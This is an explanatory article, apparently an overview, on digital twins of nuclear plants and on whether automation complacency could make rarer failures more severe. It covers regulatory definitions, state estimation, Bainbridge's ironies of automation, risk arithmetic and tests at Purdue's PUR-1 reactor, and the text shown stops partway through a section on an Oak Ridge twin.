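# Digital twins of nuclear plants and automation complacency in safety decisions

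## What a digital twin of a nuclear plant is and what operators do with it

A digital twin of a nuclear plant is a computer model of all or part of the plant, kept up to date with live plant data. Its output informs or directs what people and machines do there. Engineers use these models to estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly, to spot equipment that is wearing out and, in a few experiments, to move the controls. Utilities hope they will make maintenance cheaper and unplanned shutdowns less frequent. Designers of small new reactors are also interested because several of their plans assume far fewer staff than today's plants employ.

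Psychologists who study automation have long observed that people check a machine less when it is usually right. If that happens with digital twins, a plant could have fewer small upsets but cope worse with those that still occur. No field study appears to have compared the severity of a nuclear plant's failures before and after it adopted a twin, so this is still a hypothesis. The evidence for and against it comes from engineering tests, laboratories, simulators and accident records.

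### The regulator's description

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has sponsored research into how twins might change its own work. The NRC's *Digital Twins* page defines a twin as a virtual representation of an entity, process or system, synchronised with it often and faithfully enough to maintain "state concurrence", meaning that the state of the model matches the state of the plant. The NRC describes four elements: the plant, the twin, the data that flow from the plant to the twin, and the actions and recommendations that flow back. The return flow may be a diagnosis, a picture on a screen, a suggestion about maintenance or a control signal.

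How often a twin needs updating depends on the equipment. Yadav, Wells and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies*, a report for the NRC, suggest that a twin of a reactor core may need an update every fraction of a second, while a twin of a concrete structure may need one only every few weeks or months. A twin's purpose also determines what goes into it. A twin for scheduling a pump's maintenance and a twin for controlling the same pump could have different inputs, calculations and outputs. A twin can therefore be accurate for its intended purpose and still leave out a problem that occurs in the plant.

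*Digital Twin Concepts with Uncertainty for Nuclear Power Applications* collects several stricter definitions, including one that requires a one-to-one replica with every component relevant to the simulation and another that emphasizes a two-way mapping between the physical object and the model. The NRC's wording requires less completeness and is probably closer to what anyone will build.

### Models, simulators and shadows

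Nuclear engineers have used computer models for decades, but most of these are not digital twins. A design code calculates how neutrons, heat and water behave in a reactor of a given shape, under conditions an engineer supplies. In *Evaluation of Digital Twin Modeling and Simulation*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Hahn, deCastro and colleagues (2023) point out that such a model need not correspond to any physical plant. The most detailed codes also run more slowly than the reactor itself, so a model that must run in real time has to leave out some detail.

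A full-scope simulator, on which operators train and take licensing tests, closely reproduces one particular plant's control room and the behaviour of all its main systems. But according to Yadav and colleagues, engineers map plant data onto the simulator only periodically, and between updates it has no connection to the plant's current condition. A crew can rehearse a coolant pump failure on it but cannot use it to find out how worn the real pump is. The distinction between a simulator and a digital twin is not always clear in usage. In 2020, a French consortium that includes the utility EDF set out to build a "digital twin" of every nuclear unit in France for operator training and engineering studies. Whether these are twins in the NRC's sense depends on whether they receive live data.

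Digital twins are hardest to distinguish from digital shadows. In a shadow, data flow automatically from the plant to the model but not back, so a person has to decide on any change based on the model's output and make it by hand. Hahn and colleagues reserve "digital twin" for a closed loop in which information moves automatically in both directions, and they expected most nuclear applications to be closer to shadows. They concede that some people in the industry would call all of these twins.

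If a screen recommends slowing down a pump, the NRC considers it part of a digital twin, because it counts recommendations as part of the return flow to the plant, while the Sandia group considers it part of a digital shadow. The NRC's broader definition is better for studying complacency because it includes systems whose advice reaches the plant through a person, who may stop checking that advice. Under both definitions, a model that only records the plant's condition, and that nobody consults before making decisions, is a shadow.

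### How live data correct the model

What the crew sees on the screen is usually a state estimate, the twin's current best value for some plant quantity. A common way to compute one is to let the model predict the value and then move the prediction part of the way towards what the sensor reads:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight that ranges from 0, where only the model counts, to 1, where only the sensor counts. The Kalman filter, the best-known method of this kind, calculates K from the errors that engineers expect in the model and the sensor. If the prediction of a coolant level is typically off by 10 cm and the gauge by 20 cm, K is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2.

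Suppose the coolant in a vessel stood at 5.0 m at the last update. The pumps are steady and the model contains no leak, so it predicts 5.0 m again. The gauge now reads 4.5 m. The new estimate is 5.0 + 0.2 × (4.5 − 5.0) = 4.9 m.

This is usually sensible, because gauges are noisy and an estimate that jumped to every reading would be of little use. But if the gauge was right and a leak has begun, the screen now shows the level 40 cm too high. If the level holds at 4.5 m, later updates will close the gap (4.82 m, then 4.76 m, and so on). If it keeps falling by 5 cm between updates while the model still predicts no loss, the estimate will settle about 20 cm too high for as long as the leak lasts. A gauge stuck at 5.0 m would be worse, because the difference between prediction and measurement, which should trigger a warning, would stay at zero while the vessel drained.

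Some twins replace this formula with machine-learning models that engineers refit as new data arrive. Their designers face much the same decision about how far to trust a surprising measurement over the model's prediction.

### How much authority a twin has

Human-factors engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which jobs go to people, which to automatic systems and which to both. NRC slides quote this definition from the agency's review guidance. For digital twins, three levels of authority are enough.

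A monitoring twin estimates the condition of equipment and leaves people to decide what to do. EDF's steam-generator twins in Britain are monitoring twins. According to the Digital Twin Hub, EDF uses them to understand how components it cannot replace are behaving and whether they remain safe to run. An advising twin also supplies a forecast or recommendation meant to shape a particular decision, such as when to take a machine out of service. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's twin for the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, tracks equipment health to inform decisions and avoid unplanned shutdowns, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GVH SMR gets digital twin*.

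An acting twin sends its output to the reactor's controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, a program that learns by trial and error. The instructions moved an auxiliary control rod, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. In 2023 Hahn and colleagues had called automatic changes to a nuclear power plant without human intervention "unacceptable in the current environment". The PUR-1 test shows that an acting twin has been used on a real reactor, but small power adjustments at a university reactor do not overturn that judgement about power stations.

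Yadav and colleagues note that nuclear plants have traditionally relied on controllers that respond when a measured value strays from a set point, and that some automatic safety functions already run with little or no operator involvement. A digital twin that acts on the plant can instead respond to an estimate or forecast from a model, which may be wrong in ways a single gauge cannot be.

The protection system is outside all three grades. It is separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when set limits are crossed, whatever the normal controls are doing, and at PUR-1 it could override the remote loop throughout. In the example of the leaking vessel, a low enough level would trigger a shutdown even if the twin displayed 4.9 m, provided that the protection system reads the level from a sound instrument. This limits the harm that many twin errors can do, but it helps less when a planner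 has wrongly left a worn pump in service. The fuel also still needs cooling after a shutdown, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, and the crew may have to work for hours with the same wrong number on the screen.

### From working the controls to watching them

A typical control-room crew has licensed reactor operators at the panels and a senior operator who directs them. Much of a shift is quiet. The operators read the instruments, respond to alarms, run scheduled tests and line up equipment for maintenance teams. When something breaks, they work through written procedures, checking the plant's response after each step.

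*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Nuclear News by two human-factors psychologists at the NRC, describes how this job is changing. For decades, they write, operators built their expertise by handling analogue controls, reading local indicators and noticing vibration and sound. In advanced reactors, they will supervise highly automated systems through digital displays and may take few manual actions in routine operation. They will mainly monitor the plant, diagnose problems and handle exceptions. With few physical cues, they will depend entirely on how clearly the displays convey the state of the plant.

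Operators who rarely intervene can become less aware of what the plant is doing, which makes it harder to step in quickly when conditions are changing. Their mental workload can also rise suddenly after long periods of low engagement. Morrow and Hughes Green say this already happens in current operations and expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. Manual skills fade when people seldom use them. Some designs would also have one control centre run several reactors, perhaps at different sites, so an operator could take the right action on the wrong unit.

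They distinguish between two kinds of design, and the difference matters a good deal for twins. In some designs, the operator can only press a basic manual shutdown. In others, the automation does nearly everything, but the designers still expect the operator to step in when something unforeseen happens. The second kind requires more of operators, because to rescue the plant they must already understand what the automation has been doing and where its limits are.

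All this is informed expectation, since the article reports no measurements of how crews perform in advanced plants, most of which are not yet running. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) takes a similar view in a January 2026 policy statement, which lists minimal staffing, greater reliance on automation and AI, and remote oversight of several reactors among the factors that will significantly affect human performance.

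### The vocabulary of over-reliance

The leaking vessel example can illustrate the remaining terms. The true water level is 4.5 m, but the twin's display shows 4.9 m. The plant's procedure requires the crew to add water when the level is below 4.7 m. An ordinary gauge on a side panel, which the crew can check, reads 4.5 m.

Situational awareness means perceiving the plant's condition, understanding it and projecting how it will change. The engineer Mica Endsley defined these three levels, and an operator can fail at any of them. An operator who looks only at the twin's display doesn't perceive that the water level is low. Another reads 4.5 m on the side gauge but assumes the instrument is faulty, and so doesn't understand that water is escaping. A third recognises the leak but calculates the time remaining from the twin's 4.9 m, and so expects the low-level shutdown later than it will come.

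Automation complacency, as Stein (2026) describes it in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, is a decline in monitoring when automation performs reliably, which makes people worse at noticing its malfunctions. An example would be a crew that used to compare the display with the side gauge every hour but stopped after a year without a disagreement. Checking less can be reasonable, because a crew with dozens of indications to watch has to ration its attention and can give less of it to an instrument with a good record. But the crew's habits adjust to how the twin performs on ordinary days, and conditions during the leak are different. Complacency may also go unnoticed for years, because whenever the twin is right, the crew gets the same result whether or not it checks.

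Automation bias shows up in what people do, and Stein separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. For example, the low-level alert uses the twin's estimate of 4.9 m, so it doesn't go off and the crew adds no water. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite other available evidence. The twin's screen might display a recommendation to reduce the flow of water into the vessel, and the operator might do it even with the 4.5 m reading visible. Complacency and bias overlap, since an operator who has stopped checking is less able to resist bad advice. But people can also look at the right gauge and still believe the screen, and checking more often would not help them.

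The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The same wrong estimate causes a different problem for the crew at each stage.

| Furthest stage the machine carries out | What happens with the 4.9 m estimate | What the crew must do to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The display shows 4.9 m | Notice the side gauge, diagnose the leak, decide to add water and add it |
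| Analysis | The display also marks the 4.5 m reading as a probable gauge fault | Reject a ready-made diagnosis, then decide and act |
| Choice | The screen recommends adding no water | Reject a recommendation and act against it |
| Action | A controller holds the inflow where it is | Realise that the controller is wrong, take over and add water |

Monitoring twins occupy the first two rows, advising twins the third and acting twins the last.

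Researchers measure routine performance and failure performance separately. Routine performance is how well the crew and twin do together while the twin's estimate is right. Failure performance is how well the crew does when the estimate is wrong, for example by 40 cm. The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. It is named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Conditional severity is the chance that an event becomes severe, given that it has occurred. For the vessel, it is the share of leaks that end in an outcome such as damaged fuel. Poor failure performance can raise conditional severity, but equipment and luck also affect it.

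### Which decisions count as safety decisions

The most obvious safety decisions are control-room actions such as adding water, reducing power or shutting down. Crews make these decisions within seconds or hours, and the plant's response soon gives them some evidence of whether they were right.

Engineers and maintenance planners also make safety decisions, usually more slowly. One of the most consequential is the operability determination, a judgement on whether equipment could still perform its safety function if needed. For example, a standby pump may start on demand but vibrate more each month, and someone has to decide whether it is still operable. If it is not, the plant may have to reduce power. Yadav and colleagues see a major opportunity for digital twins in these determinations, because a twin could combine a component's history with its current performance and give everyone involved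 the same analysis. That would make the judgements more predictable. But a wrong estimate would also reach the plant's engineers and the regulator's inspectors at the same time, and neither group would have separate figures to check it against.

Hahn and colleagues expect plants to use digital twins for maintenance first. A plant that now replaces parts on a cautious schedule could save money by replacing them when the model predicts the need. But the old schedule was cautious because operators didn't know exactly when parts would fail, and to save money the plant must trust the prediction enough to give up some of that safety margin. NRC staff have begun to look at how this might work in the periodic testing of safety equipment. In one case study, they use a machine-learning system to look for a leak inside a simulated reactor coolant pump, using simulated data.

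Licensing review is the slowest of these decisions. An operator or applicant submits evidence that a plant is safe, and the regulator's staff judge it. In Britain, EDF's steam-generator twins already contribute to the safety cases it submits to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Yadav and colleagues imagine the NRC's reviewers exploring an applicant's twin instead of reading a lengthy paper report. Twin data could also feed a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the chances of equipment failures and human errors. If a twin made a pump look healthier than it was, the calculated risk would fall even though the real risk had not changed.

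Reviewers have more time than control-room crews. Technical reviews can last months and licensing proceedings years, with several layers of staff looking at the same material. Stein argues that these conditions remove some causes of automation bias, especially haste, but introduce others, such as habits that form over years and the assumption that a colleague has already checked. Reviewers also get less feedback. A wrong coolant level may become apparent within minutes, while an optimistic estimate of wear in a safety case could go unnoticed until someone next opens up the component.

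## The argument that fewer events can mean worse ones

The worry that digital twins could make failures rarer but worse comes from an older argument about automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more a plant may depend on its human operator. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when some managers, designers and regulators hoped to eliminate human error by eliminating operators. Bainbridge thought this would leave the remaining operators with a harder job. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her short paper by late 2016.

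In a control room, the argument is that operators get less practice and pay less attention once automation takes over the routine work. When a problem arises that the automation can't handle, they take over with rusty skills and an out-of-date picture of the plant. Because the automation handles the easy upsets, only the hard ones reach the operators. The plant would therefore have fewer upsets, but a larger share of them would end badly.

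The claim about that share is a later extension of Bainbridge's reasoning, and she did not make it herself. She raised several of the best objections to the earlier steps.

### What remains for the operator

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators may end up with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers may have given little thought to helping them do those tasks. In a process plant, for example, normal running and shutdown might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are handled manually.

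But not all of the hardest cases go to the operator. Bainbridge gives a pressurised water reactor as her example of a plant where failures can develop within seconds. People can't respond that quickly, so she thought such a plant needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Protection systems now provide that response, with or without a twin, so the crew is left mostly with slower work, such as finding a leak.

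How much routine work disappears also depends on the twin's authority. An acting twin that adjusts power all day fits Bainbridge's premise well. A monitoring twin leaves operators with the same controls and takes over only some of the reading and analysis.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the whole field for treating variation in how people work as a liability to control, even though few of its solutions would work without it. If this is right, a list of the tasks a twin has taken over will probably understate what operators contributed, because nobody recorded their small adjustments.

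### Practice

When experienced operators move a process from one level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot, making the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that the skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An operator who has watched an automated process for years may therefore be inexperienced again when they have to take over. If the plant then responds oddly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is faulty equipment or the operator's last adjustment.

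Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and don't retain classroom teaching well without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Four decades later, Oil & Gas IQ's *The Paradox of Prevention*, an opinion piece in the trade press, makes the same complaint about refineries. Its evidence is an anecdote about a veteran operator at a Shell refinery in 2015, who kept a recovery sequence on a sticky note because he no longer performed it by instinct.

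The obvious reply is that operators can practise on a simulator. Bainbridge recommended this where hands-on control during a shift was impractical, and nuclear operators already train on full-scope simulators. Oil & Gas IQ treats nuclear power and aviation as exceptions to its argument because of such training. Nuclear operators also never learned to handle a major leak from running a reactor at steady power, so taking away more of their routine work probably erodes their accident skills less than it would in a plant where people stabilise the process by hand every day.

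Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they can teach only general strategies for handling one. A crew that rehearses with a twin that is always right will also learn to rely on it. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. That is hard to reconcile with a business case based on lower staffing costs.

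### Attention and the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log is an old remedy for inattention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

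A real shift is more varied than a vigilance experiment, and automation can free up attention as well as reduce it. In one study Bainbridge describes, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported that under autopilot they planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they didn't have to fly the plane at the same time. Operators also sometimes take back control. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

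A harder problem is that people who have only been watching a process perform worse when they have to take control of it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's explanation is that operators who control a plant keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. This picture takes time to build, and some manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act with a much less developed picture. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling manually than while monitoring automation.

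Automation can also hide the failure. Suppose the leaking vessel from earlier has an automatic controller that adds water whenever the level drops. The level stays at 5.0 m while the leak grows, and the crew sees nothing unusual on the level gauge until the controller runs out of water. Bainbridge called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

A digital twin might help here. If water keeps flowing in and the level doesn't rise, the water must be going somewhere else, and a twin that tracks both inflow and level can display the mismatch long before the level falls. This would restore some of the crew's awareness of the plant's state that ordinary automation had taken away. It depends on sound data, though, and a slowly drifting sensor can mislead both the twin and the crew.

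The argument also depends on whether reading a good display gives people the same understanding as working out the answer. Bainbridge suspected it might not, because people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. *Data in context* (2021), a paper on digital displays in factories, similarly suggests that operators may trust relations that look complete and fail to notice mistakes in them, but neither work tests the idea.

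Bainbridge goes further and says that when a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check it in real time. That seems too strong for a twin. An operator can't recompute an estimate drawn from hundreds of sensors, but can compare a water level with an independent gauge if one exists and there is time to look at it.

### Who applies the argument to digital twins

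In *Digital Twin* (2019), a broad survey of the technology, Rasheed, San and Kvamsdal discuss Bainbridge in one paragraph. They expect that preparing people for unexpected events after long inactivity will be a major challenge and that twins will free workers for more creative work, but they offer no data on either point. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026) warns that over-reliance can erode situational awareness, while too much manual intervention can slow the response. The review states this trade-off reasonably but gives no measurements of it.

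*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes how operators misuse automation when they trust it beyond its capabilities and leave it unused when they trust it too little. In one case the review mentions, operators lost trust in a model because they frequently noticed that its predictions didn't match the actual condition of batteries. Complacency requires a twin with a good record, and operators may trust a new twin too little if it makes visible errors.

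Other writers apply the argument to neighbouring technologies. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) warns that an assistant's persuasive recommendations could cause control-room staff to lose their expertise, "with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to programmers who review code written by AI, and draws partly on their own accounts. Oil & Gas IQ comes closest to the full claim. It shows routine reliability rising with automation while the ability to handle a novel event falls sharply. But it doesn't mention digital twins, and its curve is a sketch based on a general law about stimulation and performance.

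These works establish that the concern is plausible and that people in several industries share it, but none shows that a digital twin made a failure worse. The experiments on the lumberjack effect test the human part of the argument more directly.

### A worse share can still mean fewer severe events

Suppose a plant has 10 upsets a year and 1% of them become severe, which is 0.1 severe events a year, or one every ten years. The plant then adopts a digital twin, which cuts the upsets to 2 a year, but the operators are less ready and 3% of the remaining upsets become severe. Each upset is now three times as likely to become severe, but the plant has 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 severe events a year, or about one every 17 years, so it is safer overall.

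The break-even point is 5%, because 2 × 0.05 is 0.1 again. The yearly number of severe events goes up only if the share of upsets that become severe rises by a larger factor than the number of upsets falls. If a twin prevents four upsets in five, that share can rise fivefold without increasing the yearly number of severe events, but if it prevents only one in five, the share can rise by only a quarter.

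This assumes that all severe events do the same amount of harm. If each remaining severe event did twice as much harm as before, the break-even share would fall to 2.5%, and the plant with the twin would be worse off at 3%. Failures could therefore be getting "worse" because a larger share of them are severe or because each severe one does more damage, and showing each requires different evidence.

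Any of this would also be very hard to detect in one plant's records. A plant with 2 upsets a year has 20 in a decade. If 3% of upsets become severe, the chance of a decade with no severe event is 54%. If 1% do, it is 82%. A decade without a severe event would therefore be only weak evidence that operators hadn't become three times as likely to let an upset become severe.

### When only the easy upsets disappear

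Conditional severity can rise even if every operator is as good as before. Suppose the 10 yearly upsets consist of nine easy ones, each with a 0.1% chance of becoming severe, and one hard one with a 9.1% chance. The average is (9 × 0.1% + 9.1%) / 10 = 1%, as before.

Now suppose a twin prevents eight of the easy upsets but not the hard one. Severe events fall slightly, from 0.1 to 0.092 a year. But the two remaining upsets have an average chance of turning severe of (0.1% + 9.1%) / 2 = 4.6%, more than four times the average before, because the twin has removed easy cases. Someone comparing the plant's records from before and after might well blame complacency for the rise, even though nobody has become complacent.

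| | Upsets a year | Share that become severe | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No twin | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Twin, with less-prepared operators | 2 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Twin, with only easy upsets prevented | 2 | 4.6% | 0.092 |
| Break-even | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

A fair comparison would use upsets of the same difficulty. If the hard upset still has a 9.1% chance of becoming severe, the operators are as good as they were. If that chance has risen, the response has probably got worse in some way.

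In this example, however, the twin prevented 80% of upsets but only 8% of severe events, because most of the danger already came from the hard upset. If the operators' chance of losing control of that upset rose from 9.1% to just over 9.9%, the whole reduction in severe events would be lost. A plant could therefore have far fewer upsets and still lose the safety benefit if its operators got slightly worse.

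### Better advice and less checking

A similar trade-off applies to each piece of advice. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and operators catch 80% of its errors, then 5% × 20% = 1% of its advice is wrong and uncaught. If designers cut the error rate to 2% and operators still catch 80% of the errors, that share falls to 0.4%. But operators may check less because the aid is usually right. If they catch fewer than 50% of its errors, more than 1% of the advice is wrong and uncaught, which is worse than before the improvement.

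Complacency can cancel out a modest improvement in reliability but not an enormous one. An aid that is wrong less than 1% of the time beats the original even if nobody ever checks it, as long as its errors are no more harmful than the original's. But the error rate in the rare conditions that matter is hard to know, because almost all the experience comes from ordinary days.

A lower catch rate does not prove complacency either. Suppose that, in 1,000 pieces of advice, the old aid makes 40 glaring errors, which operators always catch, and 10 subtle ones, which they always miss. They catch 80% of the errors. If the designers then fix 30 of the glaring errors, the catch rate falls to 50% (10 of 20), although operators still catch every glaring error and miss the same 10 subtle ones. Here too, the average has changed because easy cases have dropped out of it.

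Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their workload. An instruction to check everything could have the same effect on a busy crew.

### Putting the operator and the twin in one risk model

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event such as a leak, estimate how often it happens, and trace how it could develop. At each branch, a piece of equipment or the crew either succeeds or fails. If leaks occur once in 100 years, the crew fails to add water in 5% of them, and a standby pump then fails 1% of the time, that sequence occurs once in 200,000 years.

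A twin adds the possibility that its estimate is wrong and that the crew doesn't notice:

P(wrong estimate gets through) = P(twin wrong) × P(crew misses it, given that the twin is wrong)

The crew's ordinary error rate may be too low to use for the last term if the crew relies on the twin. Suppose the twin is wrong in 2% of leaks, and a crew working without it would misjudge 5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.1% of leaks. But if the crew usually relies on the twin and misses half of its errors, the crew accepts a wrong estimate in 1% of leaks, ten times as often. The crew might still do better than it would without the twin. The danger is that a utility uses the 0.1% figure to justify a smaller crew or a longer maintenance interval.

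There are several reasons to expect the twin and the crew to err at the same time. Both may depend on the same faulty sensor. An unfamiliar fault is likely to cause errors in both an incomplete model and the judgment of people trained on it. The twin's display can also change how operators read other evidence. How often they check the twin depends on how reliable it has been, so an analyst who lowers the twin's error rate from 5% to 2% can't simply assume the crew will still catch 80% of its errors.

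A second opinion is useful when its errors differ from those of the first. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that human-machine teams gain most in complex, uncertain tasks where people and machines make different kinds of errors. A nuclear crew would therefore probably benefit more from a gauge that doesn't feed the twin than from a second screen showing the twin's estimate.

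Researchers have begun to build risk models of this relationship. In *On Modeling Human-Digital Twin Interactions and their Safety Risk Impact*, Fisher, Fargusson and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first to address how interactions between people and digital twins affect a nuclear plant's risk. The NRC sponsored the work, which concentrates on maintenance supported by a twin. *Theoretical Foundation of Modeling Human-Digital Twin Interactions* (Fargusson, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, covers the theory. Fisher and colleagues present their work as progress on a method, and their summary gives no measured rate at which maintenance staff accept wrong advice from a twin. A model of this kind needs that rate, and without measurements an analyst would have to assume it or borrow it from another setting.

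### NuHF-Claw and its inputs

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose software that would estimate the risk of operator error while the crew is working. They developed it at Tsinghua University in Beijing with a simulator of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. A neural network uses the simulated plant data to identify what has gone wrong. The software then matches the written procedure to the screens and buttons the operator will use. A model of human thought and movement, which the paper calls a digital twin of the operator, estimates how long the operator will take to carry out the procedure, and a language model estimates the chance of a mental error. If the combined risk is too high, the software can only suggest an action, which the operator must approve.

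The time estimate shows how much an assumed number can matter. Xiao and colleagues use a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which some attempts take much longer than the typical one. If the crew has a fixed amount of time available, the chance of running out is:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(time available / median time needed) / σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how widely the times vary. Xiao and colleagues take σ = 0.28 from NRC guidance. If a task typically takes 10 minutes and the crew has 20, the formula gives a 0.7% chance that they finish too late. If a wrong estimate on the twin's screen hides the problem for the first 5 minutes, only 15 remain and the chance rises to 7.4%, about eleven times as high. But if σ were 0.5, the chance would be 8.3% even without the delay, so the result depends on how well 0.28 describes crews working with a twin.

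| Input to NuHF-Claw | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plant readings | Full-scope simulator | Recorded, but from a simulated plant |
| Cause of the upset | Neural network | Inferred from the readings |
| Typical time needed | Model of the operator | Calculated, then compared with participants' cursor movements |
| Spread of times (σ) | NRC guidance | Assumed |
| Workload | Model of the operator | Calculated, then compared with questionnaires |
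| Chance of a mental error | Language model using an NRC method | Estimated |

The participants were students, not licensed operators. The paper describes three graduate students in its account of the experiment but refers to six participants in its results. They circled each action on a card before taking it and crossed it off afterwards, which, according to Xiao and colleagues, effectively eliminated errors of omission. That may be good practice in a control room, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about people who fail to act because automation gave them no prompt.

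More seriously, the risk calculation has no term for a wrong diagnosis by the neural network. Xiao and colleagues say that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand. It may do so, but it adds the network's own errors, and every later step depends on the network's diagnosis. If the network identifies the wrong fault, the software could select the wrong procedure and then correctly calculate that the operator is very likely to carry it out without a mistake.

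The paper reports a good match between its model and the participants' times, but it gives no error probabilities to compare with actual failures. Xiao and colleagues leave long trials with active control-room crews to future work.

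## What engineering tests of reactor twins have shown

Engineering tests can help show how often a digital twin is wrong, but not how often a crew accepts its errors. Engineers typically run a twin alongside a reactor, or alongside a detailed simulation of one, and compare the results. The main tests so far have used a small reactor at Purdue University, a planned power reactor and a simulated salt-cooled plant. None measured how well an operator performed with the twin.

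### The twin of Purdue's reactor

PUR-1 generates roughly enough power to run ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It suits this research because Purdue replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019, so software can easily collect its data.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that receives these data about once a second through a one-way link. Nothing it calculates can reach the reactor's own controls. Its commands go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, where a motor moves a small rod containing indium foils. Moving the rod causes a slight change in the number of neutrons in the core, which the reactor's detectors can pick up.

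One detailed calculation of the neutrons in the core took about two hours at first, and one of heat and flow took more than eight. Both were far too slow for a twin that updates every second, so the team ran about 2,500 neutron calculations in advance, with the control rods at different heights, and used the results to train a surrogate, a fast approximation of the slower model.

Theos and colleagues checked the twin's parts separately and also tested the whole twin. For the whole-twin test, they took the reactor from zero to 10% power, up to 65% and back to zero, twice. The twin's power estimate differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. They attribute the difference mainly to possible errors in the curves that relate rod position to reactor behaviour, and to errors that pass from one model to the next.

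| Part of the twin | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed neutron model | Gold foils irradiated at the edge of the core | 6.75% |
| Heat and flow model | Earlier measurements of pool temperature | 1.37% |
| Model of power over time | Recorded reactor data | 6.89% |
| Neutron surrogate | Detailed neutron model | 3.62% |
| Neutron surrogate | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Whole twin | Measured reactor power | 9.2% |

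The surrogate's error was about five times as large against the gold-foil measurements as against the model it was trained on. Many twins can be compared only with a simulation, so their published accuracy may also be overstated. The surrogate was off by as much as 70% in some places, mostly near the control rods and the edges of the modelled region, where there are so few neutrons that a small absolute error is a large percentage.

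An average error of 9.2% meets the team's target of at least 90% accuracy, but at 65% power that error would be about 6 percentage points, which is a lot if a safety decision depends on it. Operators can read the power directly from an instrument. They would need the twin more for quantities such as the distribution of neutrons inside the core, for which they have no continuous measurement to check it against.

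The displayed values also differ in age. The main neutron and power estimates arrived within a second, but the temperature forecast took about 100 seconds to calculate, so it was based on conditions that were already that old when it appeared. If the network loses data, the twin's Kalman filter continues on the model's prediction alone. An operator would need to know when this was happening, because the number on the screen would keep updating without new measurements.

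Human operators ran the reactor and started a forecast before moving a control rod. A panel could show them the likely consequences and a recommended action. Theos and colleagues write that the display supports "consistent situational awareness", but they measured only the twin's errors and delays and did not test what the operators noticed or understood.

### The remote test of July 2026

In the test described earlier, computers in Idaho and Virginia adjusted PUR-1's power to smooth out small fluctuations, rather than only giving advice. The test builds on digital-twin work that Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University demonstrated in 2023, according to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026).

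The test showed that a control loop can work across three distant sites in real time. Neither Idaho National Laboratory nor Nuclear News gave figures for the fluctuations before and after, the delay or the length of the run, so how well the loop worked is harder to judge. They also reported no comparison with a human operator doing the same job. The published accounts do not describe what the people on site were watching or whether they would have noticed a bad command.

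### One decision by the Oak Ridge twin

The BWRX-300 twin is meant to help a plant avoid trips (automatic shutdowns). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Small modular reactors gain competitive edge with new digital twin* presents fewer unplanned shutdowns as a way to lower operating costs.

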